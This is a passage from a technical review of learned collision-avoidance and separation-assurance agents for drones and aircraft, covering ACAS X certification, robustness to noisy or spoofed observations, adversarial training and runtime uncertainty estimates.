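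This difference affects approval. Brittain and colleagues considered ACAS X a useful precedent for their air taxi agents but wrote in 2023 that its approval process would need to change for neural networks. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that modern implementations compress the ACAS X table with deep neural networks. A compressed table only approximates the original, so checking the original entries would not be enough to verify it.

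### Certification and use

Regulators accept ACAS Xa, the version for large commercial aircraft, but official sources do not confirm that airliners are flying with it. The FAA's equipment standard took effect in February 2020, and the international provisions in ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* applied from 3 November 2022. Maggard (2023) reported in a September FAA presentation, *Collision Avoidance Systems*, that US operating rules allowed ACAS Xa but that nobody had applied for or received certification under the 2020 standard.

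*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) permits ACAS Xa as an alternative to the latest version of TCAS II. Turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg or may carry more than 19 passengers must have one of the two systems, but unmanned aircraft are exempt. The rule took effect on 10 March 2025, according to FlightGlobal. A month later, EUROCONTROL wrote that it was unclear when the first aircraft with ACAS Xa would fly in Europe, because some components still needed approval and manufacturers might not have equipment available.

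ACAS X has two versions for drones. Standards were published in 2020 for ACAS Xu and in 2022 for ACAS sXu, which is for smaller drones. Neither was approved for European airspace as of April 2025. Sagetech has completed three flight test events with ACAS Xr, a variant for helicopters and air taxis. Each event included planned encounters.

The FAA's safety criteria for ACAS Xa have the same asymmetry as the worked example. Maggard explains that a missing or incorrect advisory counts as a hazardous failure, while a false one counts as a major failure, which is less severe.

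### What learned agents use instead

Few learned agents calculate a belief explicitly. The closest substitute is a filter, such as a tracker, that cleans up the reports before they reach the policy. Most filters output a single best estimate and discard the probabilities of the alternatives. In the worked example, an estimate of the most likely state would lead the agent to hold its course. An average can be even worse, because if an intruder is equally likely to turn left or right, its average predicted path runs straight ahead, where it will not go. Developers can give the policy the variance of the estimate, but a large variance does not show whether the intruder has two distinct options or is just hard to locate.

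A recurrent network can combine reports itself by keeping an internal summary h and updating it with each observation, hₖ = f(hₖ₋₁, oₖ). This has the same structure as the belief update, but training determines what the summary contains, with no guarantee that it represents correct probabilities. An agent that trained with single missing reports may have learned nothing useful about a 20-minute jamming episode. A network with a short memory can also run out of measurements. The drone policy of Waltz and colleagues processed three one-second observations at a time, so after three missing reports in a row it would have no measurement left.

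In 2021, Brittain and Wei used a recurrent network to process the neighbouring aircraft one by one, so that their number could vary, rather than to provide memory over time. Attention, the weighted average described earlier, now often replaces the recurrent network for this purpose, but it loses the number of intruders. Three intruders with identical data produce the same average as one, because the weights add up to 1. Data on intruders to the left and right can also partly cancel. Attention can only weight aircraft that appear in the data, so it does not compensate for missing ones.

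Other designs pass information between aircraft. In *Multi-UAV Conflict Resolution with Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Isufaj, Omeri and Piera represent traffic as a graph, where communication between connected drones helps them develop cooperative strategies. An agent can then use information that its own sensors did not supply, but it depends on the communication link, and a false report to one drone can affect its neighbours' decisions.

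The simplest substitute for observing every aircraft is to observe only the nearest few, as Badea and colleagues did in 2022 with the nearest two. But distance is a poor guide to danger. An airliner 6 miles away on a parallel course may never come closer, while one approaching head-on from 20 miles away will be 5 miles away after one minute if both aircraft are flying at 450 knots. If the two nearest aircraft are on parallel courses, the agent receives no data on the one approaching head-on.

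### Lost links and defective sensors

Brittain and colleagues tested their New York air taxi agents under three disturbances. They measured safety by the risk ratio, the probability of an NMAC with the agents divided by the probability without them. A ratio of 0.05 means the agents prevented 95 per cent of NMACs. They compared the agents with their 2020 algorithm, which they had extended to let aircraft change altitude.

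The first disturbance was Gaussian ADS-B noise, with a standard deviation of 0.0001 degrees in latitude and longitude and 100 feet in altitude. The horizontal standard deviation is about 11 metres or less, which is 7 per cent of the 500-foot NMAC distance. The vertical one equals the 100-foot NMAC limit, though the lanes were 300 feet apart. The new agents had a lower risk ratio with noise than the older ones had with exact data. This mainly shows that the new agents were better overall, although Brittain and colleagues consider it evidence of robustness. The new agents had also trained on about nine times as many simulated steps (2.36 billion against 256 million).

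The second disturbance was lost communication, in a fleet of 100 aircraft. Each aircraft had a set probability of having a data link, and those without a link received no data on other aircraft for their entire flight. The risk ratio rose as more aircraft lacked links, though much less for the new agents than for the old. The agents' inputs didn't indicate whether the link was working, so an aircraft without a link had the same observation as an aircraft alone in the sky. Adding such an indicator would let the policy learn to behave differently in the two cases. The test did not include links that fail and recover during a flight, which is the case where memory would help most.

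The third disturbance was unequipped aircraft, which kept to their planned speeds and altitudes regardless of other traffic. When at least 95 per cent of aircraft had the new policy, the risk ratio was 0.05. When 75 per cent or fewer were equipped, the older algorithm was safer. This could happen if the new policy had learned to rely on nearby aircraft cooperating. In a test with only equipped aircraft, the new policy would have appeared safer than the older algorithm.

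Fremond and colleagues combined positioning noise, lost communication and sensor defects in training. Their system is a ground-based service meant as a safety net for drones and air taxis. One shared transformer, a network built from layers of attention, makes a separate decision for each aircraft. Some of the traffic was non-cooperative, so the service could direct only part of it. They trained several variants of the policy with these disturbances and compared them with a baseline trained in ideal conditions.

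The most resilient variant, which trained with several disturbances at once, had a third as many critical safety violations as the baseline in non-cooperative traffic. This result supports disturbance training much more strongly than the drone study by Vlaskin and colleagues, in which training with Gaussian position noise made little difference. The types of disturbance may explain the contrast, since lost links and neighbours that won't give way are more likely than small position errors to change the best action. But because the variant trained with the disturbances together, the reduction can't be credited to any one of them. The ratio also doesn't show how much risk remains, since a fall from 30 violations to 10 gives the same ratio as a fall from 3 to 1.

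The variant stayed robust when cooperative aircraft shared the airspace with non-cooperative ones whose plans did not change. It was somewhat weaker when all the other traffic was non-cooperative and changed its plans during flight.

Simulations with airliners and light aircraft had a worse outcome. Fremond and colleagues conclude that integrating drones into the existing airspace classes remains hazardous with a ground-based service of this kind, because its short look-ahead leaves too little time to react. A drone flying at 15 metres per second needs more than six minutes to cover 3 nautical miles, so with a warning of a minute or two it could not restore that separation from an airliner by its own movement, even with more accurate sensors.

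In an earlier paper, *Adaptive Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Solver for Tactical Conflict Resolution* (2025), Fremond, Xu and Inalhan examined a different kind of mismatch by training models for different layouts of urban airspace and testing how well each model worked in the case studies for the other layouts.

### Neighbours that follow other rules

The hidden state also includes how neighbouring aircraft will behave, and a wrong assumption about this can be fatal even when positions are accurate. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, TCAS II issued a climb advisory to a Tupolev 154 and a descend advisory to a Boeing 757. The Tupolev's pilot instead followed a controller's instruction to descend, the Boeing's crew followed their advisory, and the collision killed 71 people. EUROCONTROL explains that the version of TCAS then in use failed to reverse its advisories if two aircraft converging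 in altitude stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically.

The next version detects this situation and can reverse the advisory for the aircraft that is complying. It reverses the advisory only if at least 10 seconds have passed since the first one and at least 4 seconds remain before the closest approach. An earlier reversal would not give the pilot enough time to obey the first advisory, and a later one would leave little chance of a correct response.

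An agent can recognise an uncooperative neighbour by updating a belief about it. Suppose that 10 per cent of aircraft never give way, while the others start to do so with a probability of 60 per cent at each step. After three steps without a response, the probability that the neighbour is uncooperative has risen to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4³) = 0.63.

A policy that receives only current positions and velocities cannot make this inference, because it has no record of the three steps. The evidence also loses value if neighbours change their behaviour during the encounter, which may be why the policy of Fremond and colleagues performed worse against such traffic. If aircraft shared their plans, less of the state would be hidden. *The Benefits of Using Intent Information in Tactical Conflict Resolution* (Badea, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2025) investigates this for drones flying above city streets.

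Pilots flying under visual flight rules are especially hard to predict, because they avoid other aircraft mainly by sight and often choose their own route. *Reinforcement Learning for UAV Adaptive Conflict Detection and Resolution with VFR-dominated Aircraft* (2026) describes a policy that steers an agile drone around such aircraft. The policy was trained in simulation with Proximal Policy Optimization, against pilot behaviour that varied randomly. Its inputs included positions, distances and headings, along with risk warnings and recent avoidance manoeuvres, which provide a simple form of memory.

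The trained policy produced collision-free flights and responded to sudden intrusions. However, the researchers used their own model to generate the simulated pilots' randomness, and real pilots may behave in ways the model does not include.

Neighbours may also have learned policies of their own. Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, simulated two delivery companies with 10 drones each over Frisco, near Dallas. The drones flew fixed routes of about 10 kilometres, with two merges and an intersection, and could change only their speed, once every 3 seconds. If two drones came within 100 metres of each other, the simulation counted a near mid-air collision (NMAC) and removed both.

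Each company either trained its own policy, which it did not share, or used a fixed set of rules. Company A always had strong drones, with a top speed of 45 metres per second and a sensing range of 1,000 metres. Company B had either the same drones or weaker ones, with a top speed of 30 metres per second and a sensing range of 750 metres.

| Policies of A and B | B's drones | NMACs per run | Drones that finished safely, out of 20 | Mean flight time of A / B, minutes |
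|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and rules | Weaker | 0.77 | 18.53 | 5.88 / 7.13 |
| Learned and learned | Weaker | 0.22 | 19.55 | 7.23 / 8.94 |
| Learned and rules | Weaker | 0.006 | 19.98 | 6.58 / 7.60 |
| Rules and rules | Same | 0.53 | 19.42 | 5.05 / 5.05 |
| Learned and learned | Same | 0.30 | 19.79 | 7.42 / 7.54 |
| Learned and rules | Same | 0.14 | 19.90 | 5.46 / 5.02 |

Two separately trained policies had 71 per cent fewer near mid-air collisions than two rule-based fleets when the drones differed, and 43 per cent fewer when the drones were identical. They also flew more slowly, and with identical drones their flights took almost 50 per cent longer. Some of the added safety may therefore have come from flying more cautiously, which a rule-based fleet could also be programmed to do.

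The safest combination was one learned policy and one fixed set of rules. A likely reason is that the learning fleet can adapt to rules that stay the same, whereas two learning fleets each have to adapt to behavior that keeps changing. The lowest rate, 0.006 NMACs per run, would mean only about two NMACs in 300 runs, so its exact value is uncertain.

Sharifi and colleagues also conclude that the outcome favours the company with stronger drones. The weaker drones took 24 per cent longer when both policies were learned, but they already took 21 per cent longer under fixed rules, and their top speed was a third lower. Most of the gap may therefore come from their lower speed rather than from unfair treatment in conflicts.

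These tests varied how neighbours behaved but not the quality of the data. Sharifi and colleagues assumed that all drones openly shared their positions and movements, and they described no errors or missing reports. The learned policies observed only drones that would reach the next junction before them, while the fixed rules also accounted for the closest drone behind.

The fleets in the evaluation had also trained their policies together, so the results do not show what would happen if a third company arrived or if one company updated its policy without retraining the other's.

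## Training against worst-case false observations

Random errors rarely combine in the most harmful way. Suppose a drone agent receives 24 numbers: two position coordinates, a heading and a speed for itself and for each of five neighbours. If each error is equally likely to raise or lower the apparent danger, all 24 raise it only about once in 17 million observations. If each error is also evenly distributed up to its limit and can change the apparent danger by at most 1 unit, random errors typically change the total by about 3 units, while the worst combination changes it by 24. An agent that trains on random noise therefore gets almost no practice with the worst combinations, although a spoofer could aim for them.

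The timing of false observations also matters. In *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested agents that each steered a single aircraft through a simple two-dimensional simulation. For one agent, well-timed false observations at about a quarter of the time steps raised the collision rate as much as false observations at every step. Three other agents reacted much less, so the finding may not be general. But the vulnerable agent had the fewest collisions on exact data, which suggests that good performance on exact data is no evidence of robustness.

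In adversarial training, the agent practices in a simulator where an adversary selects false observations to make the agent perform badly. The adversary is either a formula or a second network. Zongo and colleagues used a formula when they applied this method to drones in March 2026.

### False observations within fixed limits

Their agents fly drones along fixed routes and control only the speed. Every second, an agent can slow down or speed up by 2.57 metres per second, or hold its speed. It observes the position, heading, speed, distance to the destination and previous action of its own drone and of up to five neighbours within 500 metres. All the positions come from GPS, so false GPS data can affect what the agent observes about its own drone and every neighbour at once.

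At each step, the agent receives the true state S with probability 1 − R. With probability R, it receives a false observation Ξ instead, which must satisfy

|Ξᵢ − Sᵢ| ≤ κᵢ

for every entry i. The limits κ were 60 metres for each position coordinate, 2 metres per second for speed and 5 degrees for heading. The 60-metre limit reflects measured GPS errors in cities.

This is an R-contamination model. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the idea to Peter Huber's 1965 work on statistical estimates that withstand a fraction of bad data. The adversary chooses the content of each false observation, but false observations occur at random. The model therefore leaves out the well-timed errors that Wang and colleagues found so effective.

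The false observation does not change the drones' actual positions. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) distinguishes this setting from robust Markov decision processes, an older approach in which the worst case is in how the environment responds to an action. In air traffic, the older approach would suit traffic noise such as an unexpected wind, whereas false observations are sensor noise.

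As in training with random noise, the reward depends on the true positions. The penalty for each neighbour grows from 0 at 500 metres to 0.08 at 100 metres. Below 100 metres, which counts as an NMAC in this experiment, the agent receives a further penalty of 1. Speed changes carry a very small penalty.

### Deriving the worst observation

Zongo and colleagues define the worst false observation as the one with the lowest value V(Ξ) within the limits. V is the critic, the network's estimate of future rewards. Searching for the exact minimum at every training step would be slow, because the critic is a nonlinear function of up to 36 entries. They therefore replace it with a linear approximation around the true state,

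V(Ξ) ≈ V(S) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ,

where δᵢ = Ξᵢ − Sᵢ is the error in entry i, and gᵢ is the slope of V with respect to that entry.

V(S) does not depend on the error, and each term in the sum depends on only one δᵢ, so the terms can be minimized separately. If gᵢ is positive, the lowest possible value of gᵢδᵢ comes from δᵢ = −κᵢ. If gᵢ is negative, it comes from δᵢ = +κᵢ. Together, these choices give

Ξ* = S − κ sign(∇V(S)),

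where ∇V is the list of all the slopes and the multiplication is entry by entry. The critic's value at this observation is approximately

V(S) − Σᵢ κᵢ|gᵢ|.

Suppose the value rises by 0.001 for every metre a neighbour moves east, falls by 0.0005 for every metre it moves north, and falls by 0.02 for every metre per second of speed it gains. The formula then shifts the neighbour 60 metres west and 60 metres north and adds 2 metres per second to its speed. The value falls by 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.13.

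The formula uses one gradient calculation per observation, whereas many adversarial methods search in repeated steps. It moves an entry by its full limit unless the slope is exactly zero, so even a tiny slope produces a 60-metre error.

### How accurate the approximation is

If the slopes change smoothly, the error of the approximation has a limit. Let L be the greatest rate at which the gradient changes between nearby states. V can then differ from its linear approximation by at most (L/2)‖δ‖², where ‖δ‖ is the overall length of the error. Since no entry can exceed its limit, the approximate worst value differs from the exact one by at most

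(L/2)‖κ‖².

The bound is second-order, so halving the limits κ reduces it to a quarter, while the effect of the false observation falls by only about half. The approximation is therefore accurate when the observation errors are small enough.

Errors of 60 metres may not be small enough. Six drones have 12 position coordinates, so ‖κ‖² is about 43,200 square metres and the bound is 21,600L. The bound stays below 0.1, a tenth of the extra penalty for an NMAC, only if the slope of V changes by no more than about 0.0005 per metre over 100 metres. Near the NMAC distance, where the penalty jumps by 1, the slope probably changes much faster. Zongo and colleagues give no estimate of L.

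The assumption of smooth slopes also fails for their network, which uses LeakyReLU units. Each unit's output is a straight line with a kink at zero, so a network built only from these units is piecewise linear. Its gradient is constant within each region and jumps at the boundaries, where no finite L exists. They therefore give a replacement bound, G‖κ‖, where G is the largest difference between the gradient at the true state and the gradient anywhere within the limits. If no boundary lies within the limits, G is zero and the formula is exact. Otherwise, halving κ may only halve the bound.

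A kink can make the formula give the wrong answer. Suppose the value is 0.001 times a neighbour's sideways distance from the agent's drone. If the neighbour is 20 metres to the right, the worst false position is 0. But the formula shifts the neighbour by the full 60 metres, to 40 metres on the left, which looks safer than the true position.

The network also has an attention layer, whose weights depend on the data they multiply. Its output can therefore curve even between the kinks, so G would rarely be exactly zero. The replacement bound still applies, but the formula is only approximate, even within one region.

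### The frozen teacher and the two penalties

Zongo and colleagues train in two phases. They first train a nominal policy and its critic on exact observations with Proximal Policy Optimization, then freeze this network to use as the teacher. In the second phase, they train another network on a mixture of true and false observations, with R ranging from 0 to 0.5. The frozen critic supplies the gradients for the false observations throughout.

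Freezing the critic keeps the adversary stable. If the adversary used the critic that is still learning, the false observations would change with every update, and the policy might keep adapting to errors that no longer occur. However, the new policy can develop weaknesses that the frozen critic does not reveal.

Two penalties keep the new policy's decisions consistent. Both use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution p differs from another, q:

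D(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)).

The divergence is zero if the policy's action probabilities are the same on the true and false observations. Suppose a policy slows down, holds speed and accelerates with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the true observation, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on the false one. The divergence is then 0.027.

- The invariance penalty is the divergence between the new policy's action probabilities on the true observation and on the false one. It discourages the policy from changing its decision because of the error.
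- The anchoring penalty is the divergence between the teacher's action probabilities and the new policy's, both on the true observation. It discourages the new policy from forgetting how to handle good data.

A policy could eliminate the invariance penalty by ignoring its observations and always holding its speed. The anchoring penalty discourages this because the teacher changes speed when there is a conflict.

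### What the experiment found

Zongo and colleagues ran the tests in the BlueSky simulator, on two routes of about 10 kilometres that cross and later merge. They modelled the drones on Amazon's MK30, with a cruise speed of 20 metres per second and permitted speeds of 7.5 to 36 metres per second. Drones entered each route at random times, at least 30 seconds apart. The researchers ran 100 episodes for each value of R and counted NMACs.

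| Result | Nominal policy | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|
| NMACs on exact observations | Comparable | Comparable |
| Highest R with close to zero NMACs | About 0.25 | About 0.35 |
| NMACs per episode at R = 0.95 | About 18 | About 5 |

The robust policy also kept a larger minimum separation at every level of corruption, and its advantage grew as R increased. Unlike several of the noise studies described earlier, this experiment tested both policies with and without errors. The robust policy performed better under corruption without having more NMACs than the other policy on error-free data.

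At low R, even the nominal policy did well, probably because a correct observation usually arrived soon after a false one. At R = 0.35, a run of false observations lasts 1.5 seconds on average. At R = 0.95, it lasts 20 seconds, long enough for a drone at cruise speed to fly 400 metres. False positions at high R can resemble a persistent bias, because the slopes in the formula may keep the same signs for much of an encounter.

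The robust policy was trained with R as high as 0.5, but it had close to zero NMACs only up to about R = 0.35. Training at a given corruption level therefore did not make the policy safe at that level. At R = 0.95, the robust policy had about 72 per cent fewer NMACs than the nominal policy, but it still had five per episode, which is far from safe.

Even zero NMACs in 100 episodes would not rule out a true rate of about 3 per 100. Zongo and colleagues do not mention repeating the training runs, so some of the difference between the policies could come from their random starting points. They also do not report flight times. If the robust policy flew more slowly or kept larger gaps everywhere, a nominal policy with a wider margin might have achieved some of the same improvement.

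It is also unclear which critic generated the false observations in the tests. If it was the frozen teacher's critic, the robust policy faced the same adversary in testing as in training. An adversary built from the robust policy's own critic could have exposed different weaknesses.

### Removing one penalty at a time

An ablation study removes parts of a method to measure what each contributes. With only the invariance penalty, the policy had many NMACs even on exact observations. Zongo and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a stable reference, which fits the possibility that a policy becomes consistent by ignoring useful information. With only the anchoring penalty, the policy did well at low corruption but deteriorated sharply above an R of about 0.5. The full method performed best.

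The study leaves out two variants that would help explain the result. One would train on the false observations without either penalty. The other would keep both penalties but replace the worst-case errors with random errors of the same size. Without the second, it is unclear whether the improvement comes from the formula for the worst observation, from the penalties, or from training with large errors of any kind.

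### What the performance bound guarantees

Zongo and colleagues also derive a limit on how much performance the agent can lose. Let B be the average KL divergence between the policy's action probabilities on true and false observations, and let Q_max be the largest possible absolute value of future rewards. The derivation has three steps:

1. In a given state, a false observation changes the action probabilities from p to q. The resulting loss is Σₐ (p(a) − q(a))Q(S, a), which is at most 2Q_max times the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q.
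2. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to √(D(p‖q)/2). Averaged over states, the loss from one false observation is therefore at most Q_max√(2B).
3. Each future step has a probability R of a false observation, and a loss k steps ahead counts γᵏ as much. Adding up all future steps gives a factor of γR/(1 − γ).

The total expected loss is therefore at most

(γR/(1 − γ)) Q_max √(2B).

The bound grows in proportion to R, and training with the invariance penalty should reduce it by lowering B. But it is very loose at the experiment's settings. With γ = 0.99 and R = 0.35, the first factor is 34.65. If B is 0.01, then √(2B) is 0.141 and the bound is about 4.9Q_max. This is more than the largest possible loss, which is 2Q_max because values lie between −Q_max and Q_max.

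For the bound to add any information at R = 0.35, B must be below about 0.0017. This is a demanding condition. If the policy in the earlier example moved only 2.5 percentage points of probability from slowing down to holding speed, the divergence would already be 0.0019. With B = 0.01, the bound adds information only if R is below about 0.14, where the nominal policy also had almost no NMACs. (All rewards in the experiment are zero or negative. This halves both the bound and the trivial limit, so the condition on B stays the same.)

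Zongo and colleagues do not report the value of B that their policy achieved, so we cannot compare the bound with the results. The bound also applies only to the expected total reward. A small average loss could still include a rare collision, because the reward measures a fatal encounter and many minor inefficiencies on the same scale.

### Whether the adversary chooses the most harmful error

The adversary picks the observation with the lowest value, which usually makes the situation look as dangerous as possible. But this may do less harm than hiding a real threat, because an agent that receives a false warning may slow down unnecessarily and remain safe, while one that can't see the threat may do nothing.

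Suppose a neighbour is on a collision course and slowing down would prevent the collision. The numbers below are illustrative.

| False observation | Critic's value for that observation, V(Ξ) | Agent's action | Value of that action in the true state, Q(S, a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour appears closer | −0.90 | Slow down | −0.10 |
| Neighbour appears to pass clear | −0.05 | Hold speed | −0.90 |

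The formula favors the observation in the first row because its value V(Ξ) is lower, but the observation in the second row does much more harm because it leads the agent to the wrong action.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formulated the problem in a way that identifies the second row. In their state-adversarial Markov decision process, the adversary replaces the true state s with an observation ŝ from a permitted set B(s). For a fixed policy π, the value under the strongest adversary is

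Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)].

Here R(s, a, s′) is the reward, not the corruption probability, and p is the probability of each next state. The false observation ŝ affects only the policy's choice of action. The next state and the reward depend on that action and the true state s. Even an alarming false observation therefore helps the adversary only if it makes the agent choose a worse action.

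Zhang and colleagues considered an adversary that minimizes V(ŝ) and wrote that it "does not correctly reflect the setting of perturbing observations". They also tested such an adversary on simulated walking robots. The table gives average rewards (higher is better). The last column is for policies trained with a penalty on changes in their actions.

| Robot | No errors | Random errors | Lowest critic value | Strongest attack | Strongest attack, trained with penalty |
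|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 734 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 914 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 884 | 6,074 |

For two of the three robots, false observations chosen to minimize the critic's value did no more harm than random errors, while stronger attacks within the same error limits removed about 80 per cent of the reward. A policy could therefore look robust against the kind of adversary that Zongo and colleagues use and still fail against a stronger one. The robots are very different from drones in traffic, so these effects may be larger or smaller for drones.

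Zhang and colleagues' penalty resembles the invariance penalty, but they search the permitted set for the observation that changes the policy's action most. The drone method compares actions only at the one observation its formula produces. A drone policy can therefore have a very low invariance penalty and still change its action when a neighbour appears farther away.

The robots performed poorly after training on lowest-value observations without such a penalty. When half of Hopper's training steps contained these observations, its reward fell to 174 even with exact observations. This supports the result of the drone ablation, in which performance on exact data also collapsed without the anchoring penalty.

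The formula's aim affects the drone training less than the table of illustrative values might suggest, because it only determines which false observations the agent practises on. The simulator still moves the drones and calculates the reward from their true positions, so the policy learns the actual consequences of acting on those observations. However, the agent may not practise enough on the observations that hide a threat.

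False alarms can also cause harm when several drones react to each other. Errors of 60 metres in each drone's position can change their apparent relative position by 120 metres along each axis. At 20 metres per second, a drone that will reach a junction almost 6 seconds before another can therefore appear to arrive after it. If both agents then slow down by the same amount, the conflict remains. The nominal policy's 18 NMACs per episode show that the formula's errors harmed it at high R.

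Later evidence does not settle which kind of error is worse. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, used an adversary that hides danger by making neighbours appear farther away and less likely to approach. The error limits of 60 metres and 2 metres per second and the NMAC distance were the same as in the March study. Without the runtime filter, a nominal policy had 0.67 NMACs per episode at R = 1, compared with about 18 at R = 0.95 in the March study.

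The July and March results are not directly comparable. The July tests used exact headings, whereas the March tests allowed heading errors of 5 degrees. The July model also blends the true and false states at every step instead of switching between them at random, although this matters little when R is close to 1. If hiding danger does less harm, as the results suggest, one possible reason is that a neighbour 200 metres away still appears within the 500-metre detection range after the shift, so the agent still has time to react. A fair comparison would run both adversaries in the same traffic against the same policies, including the robust policy, which Zongo and Wei did not test.

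The difference between V(Ξ) and harm in the true state also affects the performance bound. Zongo and colleagues state the bound for their robust value, which includes V(Ξ), the value of actually being in the false state, but their proof limits the loss from choosing a worse action in the true state. For a policy that always held its speed, B and therefore the bound would be zero, yet V(Ξ) would still be lower than V(S) whenever the false state was more dangerous. The bound is therefore valid only for the loss in the true state.

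Zhang and colleagues proved that, under the correct formulation, there may be no policy that is best in every state, because protecting one state can require giving up performance in another. They also showed that an agent can sometimes do better by randomizing its actions, since a deterministic policy is easier to exploit. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that later work proved an optimal robust policy exists within a modified framework.

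Zhang and colleagues also derived a similarly loose performance bound. With γ = 0.99, it is informative only if false observations shift the action probabilities by a total variation distance of less than about 1 percentage point in every state. At R = 1, the drone bound requires almost the same limit, but only on average over states.

### Errors that last and other limits

Zongo and colleagues note that their results are limited by the assumption that errors are independent over time, so each observation has the same chance of being false regardless of the one before. A real spoofing attack can take control of a receiver and then shift its reported position away from the truth slowly enough to look plausible. Zongo and colleagues expect the robust policy's advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent.

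For the same reason, R is not comparable to the 5 to 40 per cent success rates they cite for spoofing attacks in the field. If 35 per cent of attacks succeed, some drones receive false positions for a long period and others receive none. With R = 0.35, every drone receives false positions about a third of the time, usually for a second or two at a time. The chance of ten false observations in a row is only about 1 in 36,000.

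Abrupt errors are also easier to detect. A shift of 60 metres along both axes moves a drone's observed position by 85 metres between two observations one second apart, although the drone's top speed is 36 metres per second. A tracker or an agent with memory could recognize such a jump as implausible, but the drone policy processes only the current observation. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) argues that an agent could earn more reward than any memoryless policy by detecting patterns in past observations. Memory would help less against a slow drift, because each new position would be consistent with the last.

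*Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) adds a limit on how much the error can change between steps. In most tests, this limit was about a fifth of the maximum error, so an error could grow from zero to its maximum in five steps and then stay there. The limit leaves the adversary fewer options, but the errors still substantially affected agents trained with earlier robust methods. One simulated robot, for example, tended to fall to one side when the errors kept pushing it in the same direction.

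Their own method trains a growing collection of agents and adversaries against each other, so the final agent depends less on one fixed adversary. They report that it was more robust than earlier methods against both persistent and independent errors. They tested each finished agent with a new adversary trained against it, which is stricter than reusing the adversary from training. *TCRL* (2026) proposes another form of adversarial training in which the permitted change between steps grows over time. Similar tests with drones would show whether the robust separation policy can handle a slow drift.

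Zongo and colleagues also acknowledge as a limitation that they did not compare their method with another robust one. Their nominal baseline shows that the complete training method helps, but not that its formula works better than repeatedly searching for the worst observation or adding random noise. Random noise would be an especially useful comparison because it takes less computation.

Finally, the model assumes that every agent receives all its data on time, with no communication delays, lost messages or neighbours whose Remote ID updates arrive at different times. A drone closing on another at 28 metres per second covers 84 metres during a 3-second delay, which is more than the 60-metre limit on the error in a position coordinate. The robust policy was not trained on such errors combined with false positions.

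## Measuring confidence and overriding the agent in operation

Adversarial training prepares an agent for the errors its developers modelled, but real errors may differ. Developers can also protect a finished policy without retraining it. They can estimate how much to trust each decision, or add a runtime safety filter, which checks or changes the policy's input or output during operation.

### How a policy can show doubt

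A policy gives each action a probability, but this is a poor measure of confidence. Training adjusts the probabilities only in situations the agent has encountered, and the network may still give one action a probability of 99 per cent in an unfamiliar sector. Developers therefore repeat the decision several times with small changes and measure how much the answers differ.

Monte Carlo dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units on each pass, so each pass uses a slightly different network. The outputs tend to be similar in situations that were common in training and to differ in unfamiliar ones. Their spread estimates model uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge that more training could reduce.

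An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. Its members usually differ more than thinned copies of one network, but developers have to train and store each one. Networks trained in the same simulator can also all give the same wrong answer.

A developer can instead keep the network fixed and run it on copies of the observation with small random errors added. The spread of the outputs then measures how sensitive the decision is to errors of that size. It will be large if a neighbouring aircraft is close to the distance at which the policy starts to slow its own aircraft, even if the agent has trained on thousands of such encounters.

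Averaging the action probabilities hides the disagreement. Suppose four passes each give slowing down and holding speed 50 per cent. In another case, two passes are certain of slowing down and two are certain of holding. The average is 50 per cent in both cases, but only in the second do the passes disagree. The following measure distinguishes them:

D = H(p̄) − (1/n) Σᵢ H(pᵢ), with H(p) = −Σₐ p(a) ln p(a).

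Here pᵢ is the set of action probabilities from pass i, p̄ is their average, and H is the entropy, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. D is 0 in the first case and 0.69 in the second.

The simplest way to turn the passes into one action is a majority vote. A more cautious rule takes the safest action that any pass recommends. Developers can also set an alarm to sound when a threshold is reached, such as at least two dissenting passes out of five. If each pass has an independent 10 per cent chance of dissenting, this alarm sounds in about 8 per cent of decisions. With 30 aircraft each making a decision every 12 seconds, that is about 12 alarms a minute, far too many for a controller to examine.

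### The 2021 safety module

Guo, Brittain and Wei (2021), in *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*, added dropout and altered observations to the 2020 attention agents, which control airliners' speeds. At each decision, the module works as follows:

1. It makes five copies of the observation, whose entries are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and adds random noise of up to 0.1 in either direction.
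2. It runs the network five times on each copy, switching off each affected unit with a probability of 20 per cent, and records the actions.
3. It draws one of the five recorded actions for each copy and takes a majority vote among the five drawn.

The agents trained in sector A, the simplest, and then flew in sectors B, C and D, which had different routes and intersections. Each score below is the number of aircraft per run that left the sector without coming within 3 miles of another, averaged over 50 runs. The score in sector C looks perfect, which suggests that 30 aircraft entered each run, as in the 2020 study.

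| Sector | No module | Altered observations only | Dropout only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 24.60 | 28.60 | 27.21 | 27.60 |
| C | 25.69 | 29.93 | 30.00 | 29.81 |
| D | 23.48 | 25.40 | 26.20 | 25.05 |

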